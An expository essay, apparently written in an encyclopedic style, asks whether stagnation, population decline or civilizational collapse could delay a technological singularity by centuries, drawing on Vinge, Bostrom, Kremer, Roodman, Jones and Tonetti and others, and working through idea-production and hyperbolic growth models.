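# Could stagnation or collapse delay a technological singularity for centuries?

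## What a singularity after a long interruption would mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology and economic output grow so much faster than before that life beyond it is hard to predict. In most versions, artificial intelligence causes it by taking over research, including the research that produces better machines, so that progress no longer depends on the number of human scientists or how fast they think. Most people who expect a singularity expect it within years or decades.

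Technological civilization might stagnate or collapse before reaching a singularity, spend centuries stuck or rebuilding, and only then reach one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) noted in *The Future of Humanity* that people who believe in a singularity usually expect it to be both sudden and soon, but that these two beliefs are logically distinct. Someone can think that runaway growth would transform the world within a few years of starting, but that it won't start for another five hundred years.

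### Superhuman minds or rising growth rates

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

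The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the essence of the singularity is the arrival of intellects that surpass ours, whether in computers, networks or enhanced humans. He thought von Neumann had been describing ordinary progress, which without such intellects would produce only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In Vinge's view, we cannot predict life after the singularity because we are not clever enough. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

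Economists usually define a singularity in terms of growth rates. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, used the word for a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. His tests, now more than a decade old, suggested that it was not near. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

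The difference is easier to see in doubling times. A doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Under ordinary exponential growth it stays constant, so an economy that doubles every 20 years, roughly Bostrom's figure for the world economy, keeps doubling every 20 years. In a Type I explosion the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In a Type II explosion it shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 40 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 40. Growth is called hyperbolic when its rate rises with the quantity fast enough for the formula to reach infinity at a finite date.

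The infinite values in singularity models need not be taken literally. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how three researchers in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed and the population is still finite; its growth had left the curve by the 1970s. Current models of an AI-driven explosion also reach infinity at a finite date, and the modellers on whom Li and colleagues build treat that point as where the model breaks down. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) likewise said that a singularity was "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", only one where the rules profoundly change. That remark is hard to reconcile with Aghion and colleagues' classification of his 1993 essay as a Type II prediction.

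Some of this confusion arises because the word "singularity" has several meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in use and sorted them into three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He observed that Vinge's founding essay used several of these meanings.

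Superhuman minds and rising growth rates would probably arrive together, but either could come without the other. Aghion and colleagues describe a superintelligence that improves itself explosively while output responds only modestly, because production still needs physical tasks that the machine cannot speed up. They also describe growth explosions caused by ordinary automation, without a self-improving mind. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, consider cases where AI does less than either, including a fall in the growth rate and a single permanent rise like the one the Industrial Revolution brought. That rise took growth from near zero to over two percent a year.

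From here on, "singularity" without qualification has the broad meaning given at the start. It has the economists' meaning in arguments about population, output and growth equations, and Vinge's in discussions of whether AI will arrive before civilization stagnates or collapses, because those depend on whether machines can do the research that people now do.

### Late or never

An interruption is a period of a century or more in which the world's technology stops advancing or goes backwards, and then starts advancing again. The definition includes the resumption because a civilization that stopped advancing for good would never have a singularity, so calling it delayed would make no sense.

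The milder form of interruption is stagnation, in which industrial society survives but innovation falls close to zero, so factories go on making what they made a century earlier. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, expects an "innovation pause" of this kind, plausibly many centuries long, once world population shrinks. Collapse is more severe, a rapid and lasting loss of population, political order and productive technology.

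How long a collapse would delay a singularity depends on whether any advanced society survives. A collapse is local if other advanced societies survive, and Bostrom points out that every collapse in history has been local. The survivors continue the failed society's work, so the world loses at most the time they need to replace its research. A collapse is global if no advanced society survives. The delay then includes the whole recovery time, from the collapse until the technology that existed before it is in general use again.

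Extinction differs from collapse because nobody remains to recover. Bostrom separates the two by whether humanity could come back. He judges that an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to kill everyone. He also imagines a pandemic that kills every person it infects and 95% or more of humanity, and notes that the species would still survive if a few groups quarantined themselves in time. Either would be an almost unimaginable disaster for the people involved, but even if only a twentieth of humanity survived, a singularity might be delayed rather than prevented.

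For a singularity to follow a collapse, the survivors would also have to rebuild, and the rebuilt civilization would have to develop the technologies that the old one was close to. Bostrom offers little more than a judgement about rebuilding: he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity survives but can never recover from. He bases this on what he can imagine, and he doesn't address how long recovery would take. He has more of an argument about what comes after rebuilding, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It states that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide will eventually be obtained. He argues that the order and speed of discovery can vary, but a neglected capability gets easier to obtain as general knowledge improves, until even a small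 effort is enough.

The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work, or humanity might continue research forever without exploring every avenue. But anyone who accepts the conjecture and thinks machines that surpass human researchers are possible should expect stagnation or a recoverable collapse to delay a singularity but not prevent it.

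### Vinge's talk on a future without a singularity

Vinge, who made the singularity famous, also contributed a good deal to the idea of a long human era with ups and downs in its place. His 1993 essay describes what people would see if the singularity never came. Hardware would level off because nobody could automate the complexity of designing it, nothing would ever "wake up", and the result would look like a golden age and also be an end of progress. His 1999 novel *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place thousands of years into such a future. That year he told Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science-fiction journal, that if technology got stuck he would expect "occasional bumps and crashes", and that humanity could recover from a crash quite fast as long as it survived.

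Vinge (2007) developed the idea in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk he gave in February 2007 to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on a scale of thousands of years. A singularity makes long-term planning nearly pointless, so he had to assume it would not happen before he could tell long-term planners anything useful.

He began with a period he called the Age of Failed Dreams, in which people never work out how to write the software. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for faster chips then drops because no one can exploit them, and manufacturers slow down even though no physical limit is in sight. Without new generations of computers, materials research also stagnates. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity is, because neither strong AI nor the technologies that depended on it ever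 arrived.

This has not aged well as a forecast. The first symptom on Vinge's list was that creating software would remain a matter of software engineering, but Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that by mid-August 2026 the company's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The rest of the talk holds up fairly well because it assumes only that no singularity happens. A war that came before machines could take over research would prevent one just as bad software would.

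To compare what might follow, Vinge drew diagrams that plotted population against technological power and left out time. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk, describes a curve that starts with fewer than 100,000 people and a largest power source of 0.3 kilowatts, passes a billion people and one-megawatt steam engines, and reaches modern plants of 13 gigawatts. Vinge remarked that even the Black Death barely makes a nick at that scale. He then drew three possible continuations of the curve.

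In A Return to MADness, environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation under mutually assured destruction (MAD), the doctrine that neither side will attack because both would perish. One "bad afternoon", they launch their weapons. The line runs backwards across the top of the diagram because population falls while destructive power is at its height. In the Long Now Foundation's account, humanity returns to the Stone Age and then dwindles to extinction, so a singularity never happens. Vinge was sceptical of some well-known claims about nuclear winter, but he worried that military planners keep raising the level of damage they consider acceptable.

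In the Golden Age, the optimistic case, population declines peacefully to about 3 billion, education and communication spread, and everyone reaches a high standard of living. Over a very long time, both population and power gradually rise again. Vinge wanted research into longer healthy lives to help bring this about, because he thought people who expect to be alive in 500 years will plan that far ahead. He also thought it reasonable that in 20,000 or 50,000 years the species would become "something greater" even without a singularity.

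Vinge's "Wheel of Time" scenario is a cycle of disasters and recoveries. In it, Earth is a dynamic planet, human technology can do terrible damage, and even good planning eventually fails, so civilization "falls (or staggers)". Vinge did not claim to know how far it would fall or for how long. He named a few books that had speculated about a first recovery, including his own novel, and asked for better references. His notes leave open how fast humanity could recover from a major catastrophe and whether it could recover fully. He complained that humanity has run only one experiment, which isn't over.

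In his own notes, Vinge still called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future, which leaves open that a catastrophe is more likely. He found the Wheel of Time "much more plausible" than the Golden Age, but both scenarios assume that no singularity happens, and he did not rank the Wheel against A Return to MADness in the notes. The Long Now Foundation's summary goes further. It says he called a singularity the most likely outcome, without excluding catastrophes, and the Wheel the most probable of the three scenarios. He may have put it that way on stage. In *MADness*, Vinge (2013) still ranked war between great powers first among threats when likelihood and destructiveness are multiplied together, and credited humanity's survival of the twentieth century more to luck than to wisdom.

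### Bostrom's four families and the date

In a paper that circulated as a draft in the same year as Vinge's talk, Bostrom sorts all long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He uses "posthumanity" for a level of technology or wealth that radically changes the human condition, whether or not anyone alters human biology. Humanity could reach it abruptly, through a singularity, or through slow growth over a long period. Vinge's nuclear scenario belongs to extinction and his Wheel to recurrent collapse. His Golden Age is mostly a plateau, perhaps followed by a gradual ascent.

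Bostrom doubts that humanity can remain forever in either recurrent collapse or a plateau, the two families of scenarios in which it neither dies out nor becomes posthuman. He argues that endless cycles of collapse and recovery would eventually end in extinction or posthumanity. A permanent plateau would need something to sustain it, and he finds the candidates weak. Physical law seems to permit posthuman technologies. Technical difficulty, if it consists of many feasible steps, would only delay them. A decision to stop would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years. These arguments apply only to permanent conditions, so they don't rule out a plateau of three hundred years. A temporary plateau or period of recurrent collapse, followed by posthumanity, would be enough to produce a delayed singularity.

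How late a singularity would come depends partly on how fast growth accelerates when nothing interrupts it. Economists model this with an idea production function, which relates the growth rate of technology to the number of researchers and to how hard new ideas are to find. The delay also depends on how long an interruption lasts and on its hazard rate, which is the chance per year that one begins, given that none has begun yet. Suppose a singularity is 40 years away without an interruption, but a global collapse comes in 20 years and recovery takes 300. If research then resumes where it stopped and at the old pace, the singularity arrives 340 years from now.

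AI may or may not come before an interruption. The faster growth accelerates, the fewer years there are for an interruption to occur, and AI might remove some of its causes. Hanson acknowledges that the innovation pause he describes need not happen if cheap human-level AI arrives before the population falls too far, because machines could then replace the missing people.

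## How growth could accelerate into a singularity

Growth speeds up when its results help produce more growth. Technology is usually thought to have this effect, because using an idea doesn't use it up. Every farmer in the world can copy the same plough design, even though two farmers can't use the same plough at once, and working out the design takes the same effort however many farmers copy it. A world with more people looking for ideas could therefore advance faster than a smaller one. Most models that predict a singularity start from this effect, and the main difference between them is how strong the effect is assumed to be.

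### The idea production function

One common form of the idea production function is

growth rate of A = α N^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, meaning how much a given amount of labour, land and equipment can produce, and N is the number of researchers. The constant α covers whatever else makes research productive, such as schools and laws. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up growth. If λ is 1, doubling N doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, doubling N less than doubles it, because some of the newcomers duplicate others' work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.

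If β is above zero, neither a fixed number of researchers nor one that grows at a constant rate leads to a singularity. With a fixed number, technology's growth rate falls towards zero. If the number grows by n percent a year, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β percent, where the extra researchers just offset the extra difficulty. For example, with λ at 1, β at 2 and researchers growing by 1 percent a year, technology improves by half a percent a year indefinitely.

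That changes if better technology itself increases the number of researchers. Suppose N rises as A^θ, so that a 1 percent improvement in technology supports θ percent more researchers. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λθ − β). Each improvement then makes the next one come faster if λθ exceeds β, but progress slows if λθ is smaller than β, even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

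For most of history θ was probably large, for the reason Thomas Malthus gave: people with more food raised more children, until the larger population brought income back to subsistence. Kremer (1993) built a model on this assumption in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He suggests that land accounts for perhaps a third of output in a poor farming economy. In that case a doubling of technology eventually supports eight times as many people, so θ is 3. If λ is 1, only a β of 3 or more would prevent acceleration.

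### Kremer's test

In the simplest version of Kremer's model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate of population should be proportional to population size. If the pace of technological progress had not depended on the number of people, the growth rate would be unrelated to population size.

Kremer compared world population with its growth rate over 37 periods between one million BC, when the world had perhaps 125,000 people, and 1990, when it had 5.3 billion. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires, and the result hardly changed when he excluded data from before 200 BC. The calendar year also rises but hardly predicts the growth rate, which suggests that the correlation is not just an accident of comparing two rising series.

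Kremer also had a test that does not depend on ancient growth rates. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from one another. If more people means faster invention, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The people of Flinders Island had died out. He puts the chance of this order arising at random at 1 in 120.

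Five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in many ways besides size. A rough calibration of the model also predicts far too few people in the Americas in 1500, about 0.06 per square kilometre, while his source gives 0.36. Still, if invention does not depend on population, the ordering of the regions needs another explanation.

### From acceleration to a date

Write Y for output or population, and suppose that

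dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The growth rate is then aY^b. If b is zero, growth is exponential, and if b is positive, it is hyperbolic. The date at which Y becomes infinite is easiest to find by following Y^(−b), which shrinks as Y grows. Its rate of change is −bY^(−b−1) times dY/dt, which comes to −ab, a constant. So Y^(−b) falls in a straight line, and when it hits zero, Y is infinite. From a starting value Y₀ this takes Y₀^(−b)/(ab) years. The current growth rate is aY₀^b, so the time left is

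1/(b × current growth rate)

Take an economy that grows by 3 percent a year with b equal to 0.5. The time left is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years, and the path looks like this:

| Years from now | Annual growth rate | Output compared with today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 times |
| 50 | 12% | 16 times |
| 60 | 30% | 100 times |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 times |
| 67 | infinite | infinite |

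The growth rate doubles only after half the time to the singularity has passed. People living through the first few decades could easily mistake the acceleration for ordinary growth with a few good years.

No real economy gets to the last row. The equation assumes that each improvement spreads instantly and immediately helps produce the next one. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman points out that real innovations take time to adopt, and that any such delay turns the infinity into a very large but finite number. The equation also leaves out energy and raw materials. When Roodman let growth use up natural resources in a simulation, output rose sharply and then crashed. We can't tell from the equation whether a singularity, a slowdown or a crash would come in place of the infinity.

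### Three extrapolations

The forecast of an infinite population on 13 November 2026 comes from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve by least squares, which gave

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left before the formula reaches infinity. The fit put that moment at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The formula was good at describing the past. A century before the deadline it gives 1.87 billion people, within a few percent of the figures Kremer later used. It failed badly afterwards, giving about 18 billion for late 2016, when the world had about 7.5 billion.

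Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied world output by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern holds, the industrial period should also end after output has grown a few hundredfold, or doubled eight to nine times. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the current doubling time at 15 years and said this period had lasted about a century, so it would be nearly over. He thought a faster period might begin within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

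Four days before posting that message, Hanson had published *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998). In that essay he used a model of saving and investment instead of a list of past jumps, and concluded that the economy might reach its fast mode in roughly a century and a half, about a hundred years later than the estimate in his message.

Roodman modeled gross world product, the world's total output, using data from 10,000 BC to 2019. He let chance events disturb growth at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention could set the economy back or push it ahead for centuries, and simulated 10,000 histories. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output avoidable, but nearly every path that started from 2019 reached it, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either side.

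That range assumes the model's form is right, but recent growth has been slower than the model implies. With Roodman's estimate of about 0.55 for b, the formula above reaches infinity in 2047 only if output was growing by about 6 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of under 4 percent a year, and at that rate the formula gives a date in the late 2060s. Roodman ran a similar check, fitting the model to each stretch of history and comparing its predictions with what came next. Output was surprisingly high relative to the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low in every figure since 1990.

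The extrapolations by Kremer, Hanson and Roodman also share much of their evidence for long-run acceleration. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of ancient output are mostly estimates of ancient population multiplied by a small, nearly constant income. Hanson (2000) explains that his output series rests on the same historical population figures that Kremer used.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

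Those data may be too poor to distinguish smooth acceleration from a series of jumps. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examined the claim that growth rose steadily with the size of the economy from the invention of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel thought it more likely that each era had its own messy pattern of growth under a rough ceiling, which farming and industry each raised. This is hard to rule out with data points centuries or millennia apart. Roodman's first two are 5,000 years apart.

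Kremer had anticipated part of the problem. An estimate of growth in 20,000 BC may be several times too high or too low, but the true rate was so close to zero that the error is tiny in absolute terms. Random mistakes in the population figures also work against his result. If historians guess too low for one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, and a small population appears to go with rapid growth. He found similar or stronger relationships in three other sets of estimates. These are good reasons to believe that growth was faster in 1900 than in Roman times, and faster in Roman times than in the Stone Age, but they don't establish what happened in between.

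In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly attacking a special case. Kremer's simplest model has b equal to 1, but the model reaches infinity at some date with any b above zero, only more slowly when b is smaller. Roodman accepted that growth may well have come in jumps, since his own model could not account for the nineteenth century, but argued that jumps don't rule out a singularity. If each new growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last, the mode after next could begin within days of the next one.

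I think Roodman is right about the destination, but the objection still matters for the date.

A smooth growth law predicts when growth should take off, but a history of three growth modes contains only two transitions, far too few to estimate when the next will come. The wait could be long, since the farming mode lasted thousands of years.

### Why acceleration stopped around 1960

Growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that this ended the feedback loop in which more output meant more food, more people and so more inventors. Once richer people began to have fewer children than they could afford, more output no longer produced more inventors.

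Kremer's model includes this ending. Population can't adjust instantly, so as technology speeds up, income per person rises. Above some level of income, people choose smaller families and population growth falls. The acceleration therefore ends because of the prosperity it creates, without any famine or shortage of resources. In the notation above, θ drops to zero or below, λθ no longer exceeds β, and growth fades unless the number of researchers rises for some other reason.

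Alexander illustrated the break with a graph of how long the world economy took to double, plotted against the number of years before 2020. A commenter objected that choosing 2020 exaggerates the break, because the latest points lie much closer to the old line if the endpoint is 2050 or 2100. A reply pointed to a version by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that plots growth against the size of the economy, which needs no endpoint and shows the same break. The break is also clear without a graph, since the population growth rate has fallen while the population has more than doubled.

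Machines did not restore the loop because, as Alexander observes, a tractor can replace many farmhands but can't invent anything. Industrial society could quickly turn money into equipment, but it could produce more researchers only slowly, by sending more people to university.

### How AI could restore the feedback

An AI system that can do research would let people use money to add researchers again. People would use output to buy computers, the computers would produce ideas, and the ideas would raise output. The number of researchers would then depend on how fast factories can build computers, rather than on the twenty years children take to grow up.

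Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, illustrates the difference with a staircase of technology on which each step takes twice as much research as the last. If the number of human researchers doubles every century, the world climbs one step per century forever. If robots do all the research instead, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them, then each step takes a fifth as long as the one before, because ten times as many researchers are doing twice as much work. If the first step takes 100 years, the next takes 20, then 4, then less than one. Growth would still accelerate if each step allowed only four times as many robots, but it would slow down if each step allowed less than twice as many.

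Clancy's example simplifies the result of Aghion, Jones and Jones. When machines do all the inventing, growth keeps accelerating if research capacity grows faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the condition λθ > β again, except that θ now measures how strongly better technology increases the number of machine researchers rather than the number of people.

Partial automation can be enough for a singularity if machine work substitutes fairly well for human work. Karnofsky, in *One Cold Link*, quotes Charles Jones's finding that a singularity follows when the automated share of research tasks reaches β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A share can't exceed 1, so this condition can be met only if β is no greater than 1. If the number of machines rises more than in proportion to technology, a smaller share is enough.

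Similar results appear in models of the whole economy. In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for workers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result is very sensitive to the returns to adding machines. If those returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase even slightly, output goes to infinity. The objection is sound for an economy whose technology doesn't improve. But if output also pays for research, better technology can make up for diminishing returns, and growth explodes over a range of parameter values. Roodman found that explosion was the normal result when he let every input, including technology, grow through investment.

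The same equation can describe AI software alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers AI systems that do all the research on improving AI. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so θ is 1 and progress accelerates if λ exceeds β. The paper uses a gap of 0.39 between λ and β and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. With these values, progress is ten times as fast after software quality has doubled about 8.5 times. This takes roughly a year and a half because each doubling is shorter than the last.

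That result depends heavily on the gap. With β slightly above λ, the same software would improve ever more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists as future work estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in a model that includes feedback from the wider economy.

### Tasks that stay slow

Even very fast progress in software might do little for the economy if other inputs improve slowly, because the slowest one ends up limiting the rest. Hanson made this argument in his 1998 essay on investment. He wrote that if generating electricity became almost free, the economy would barely change at first, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery.

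In research, this can prevent growth from accelerating at all. Clancy supposes that invention consists of many tasks, all of them essential, and that machines take over 2.3 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. The people who did those tasks move to the ones that are left. Together with population growth of 0.7 percent, this gives each remaining task 3 percent more workers a year, so the labour on it doubles about every 23 years. Since each step of the staircase needs twice as much work as the last, the world climbs one step every 23 years. That is much faster than one step per century, but the pace is the same whether machines do 1 percent of the tasks or 99 percent, and growth accelerates only when they do all of them.

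Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to put numbers on this for the American economy. They call the slow tasks "weak links". The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential, and they use 0.3. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share c of costs, output would rise only by a factor of

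(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so infinitely productive programming would add less than 2 percent to output. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work would add about 18 percent, assuming such work is a third of the economy. These figures leave out any effect on research, and they are sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ were 0.75, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would more than triple output.

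Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research and research speed up automation, and ran the model under two assumptions. If machines keep improving relative to people by 3.6 percent a year, as they have across private business, economic growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve by 9.5 percent a year, as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve.

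Their counterpart to the condition λθ > β is Φ > 1, where Φ measures how strongly output feeds back on itself through ideas and investment. Growth explodes if the condition holds. Φ is 0.95 in the business case and 2.06 in the computer case. Φ minus 1 corresponds to b, so with initial growth of 4.2 percent, the simple formula has output becoming infinite in about 23 years in the computer case. The full simulation takes about 40 years because the economy first has to automate its weak links.

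Several of these inputs are questionable. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. The computer case starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. The biggest dispute is over how soon machines will do the remaining tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest scenario of a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

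If the economists are right, a singularity will take longer to arrive, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may cause AI's dangers to arrive before its gains. AI has to strengthen nearly every link before growth takes off, but someone could do great damage much sooner by using it to break a single link, such as the financial system.

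Jones and Tonetti also assume that population grows by 1 percent a year throughout. When Φ is below 1, their long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. In the business case, the rate is 19 percent a year, though the economy approaches it extremely slowly. With a constant population, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero.

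## How falling population and harder research could halt innovation

As long as people do the research, progress depends on how many researchers there are and how hard new ideas have become to find. For two centuries, the number of researchers has grown fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. But world population will probably start to shrink this century, and some economists and philosophers think innovation could then fade to almost nothing for centuries, even without a war or plague.

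### Ideas that take more and more researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether a fixed number of researchers can keep technology improving by a fixed percentage a year. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. This ratio should stay constant if a fixed number of researchers is enough, but it fell in nearly every case they examined.

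Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Across the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet productivity grew a little more slowly at the end than at the beginning, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

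The measure of research effort for the whole economy is rough, because it includes spending on films and music and leaves out research abroad. Still, only an enormous error could produce a measured 41-fold fall in research productivity if productivity had actually stayed constant.

Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but they are among the mildest. The 18-fold increase in research was spread over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the last. This corresponds to a β of 0.2, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, meaning each doubling of productivity takes about ten times as much research as the one before. If AI research behaves like chip research, a shortage of researchers would delay a singularity much less than it would hold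 back average incomes.

Research in some fields even got easier for a while. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. A clinical trial was associated with more than 8 extra years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one in 2006.

If the number of researchers stops growing, the idea production function implies that A^β, the level of technology raised to the power β, rises by the same amount every year. Each doubling of technology multiplies A^β by 2^β, so the next doubling requires an increase in A^β that is 2^β times as large and takes 2^β times as long. That means each doubling takes four times as long as the last if β is 2, and eight times as long if β is 3. Starting from growth of 1 percent a year, the first three doublings take 150, 600 and 2,400 years with β at 2, and about 230, 1,900 and 15,000 years with β at 3.

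The philosopher William MacAskill estimates in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while productivity has grown no faster than before. The world can't repeat that increase, because only so many people can become researchers and the population will soon stop growing. MacAskill gave stagnation a 35 percent chance this century, the highest of the four paths he considered and just ahead of accelerating growth at 30 percent. If growth doesn't accelerate, stagnation is about as likely as not by his numbers.

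He also argued that the expected length of stagnation could exceed a thousand years. If someone gives a 90 percent chance that it lasts two centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts ten thousand years, the average is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years. But 1,000 of those years come from the 10 percent chance, and it is hard to see what evidence could support a stagnation that long. The same person's best guess would still be that innovation resumes after two centuries.

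### The Empty Planet

MacAskill's argument works even if population only levels off. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) models a population that falls by a constant percentage every year. In these models, income per person depends on the stock of ideas, and everyone has some chance of coming up with a new one.

The simpler model sets β to zero, so ideas never get harder to find and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If population falls by 1 percent a year, the growth rate also falls by 1 percent a year. Growth that starts at 1 percent a year is 0.99 percent the next year and about 0.98 percent the year after. Over all future years, these rates add up to 0.01/0.01 = 1. With continuous compounding, income therefore levels off at e, or about 2.7, times today's level. If population stayed constant, income in the same model would grow by 1 percent a year forever.

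In the second model, ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, close to what Bloom and colleagues found, A³ would rise by the same amount every year with a constant population, but with a shrinking one each year's increase is 1 percent smaller than the last. The first increase is 3 percent of the starting value, because raising A by 1 percent raises A³ by 3 percent. The increases add up to 0.03/0.01 = 3 times the starting value, so A³ ends at 4 times its present level and A at the cube root of 4, or 1.59 times its present level. Income levels off about 60 percent above today's.

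Part of the measured fall in research productivity may come from researchers duplicating one another's work, which would happen less as their number fell. Jones allows for this with a second pair of values, a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2, that fits the evidence about as well. With these values, income levels off about 90 percent above today's.

Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero. With the figures above, half of the remaining improvement in technology comes within about 50 to 75 years when ideas get harder to find, and within 97 years when they don't. (The paper gives 85 to 133 years and about 250, but those figures fit a population that falls by half a percent a year.)

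His formulas also make it possible to separate the two causes of the slowdown. The table shows annual growth of income per person, starting from 1 percent, with β at 3 wherever ideas get harder to find:

| Years from now | Population falls 1% a year, ideas no harder | Constant population, ideas get harder | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.61% | 0.40% | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 0.25% | 0.13% |
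| 200 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

For nearly two centuries, the increasing difficulty of research slows growth more than population decline does, but only population decline caps income. Jones stresses that a small population is very different from a shrinking one. If a population stays constant, however small, people keep producing new ideas and living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly.

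Jones argues that a shrinking population would not grow rich by inheriting more machines and buildings per person, because these would wear out faster than the population fell. They wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while population is unlikely to fall by much more than 1 percent a year.

### When population will peak

*World Population Prospects 2024* (UN, 2024) projects that world population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80 percent probability that population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent in the UN's estimate a decade earlier.

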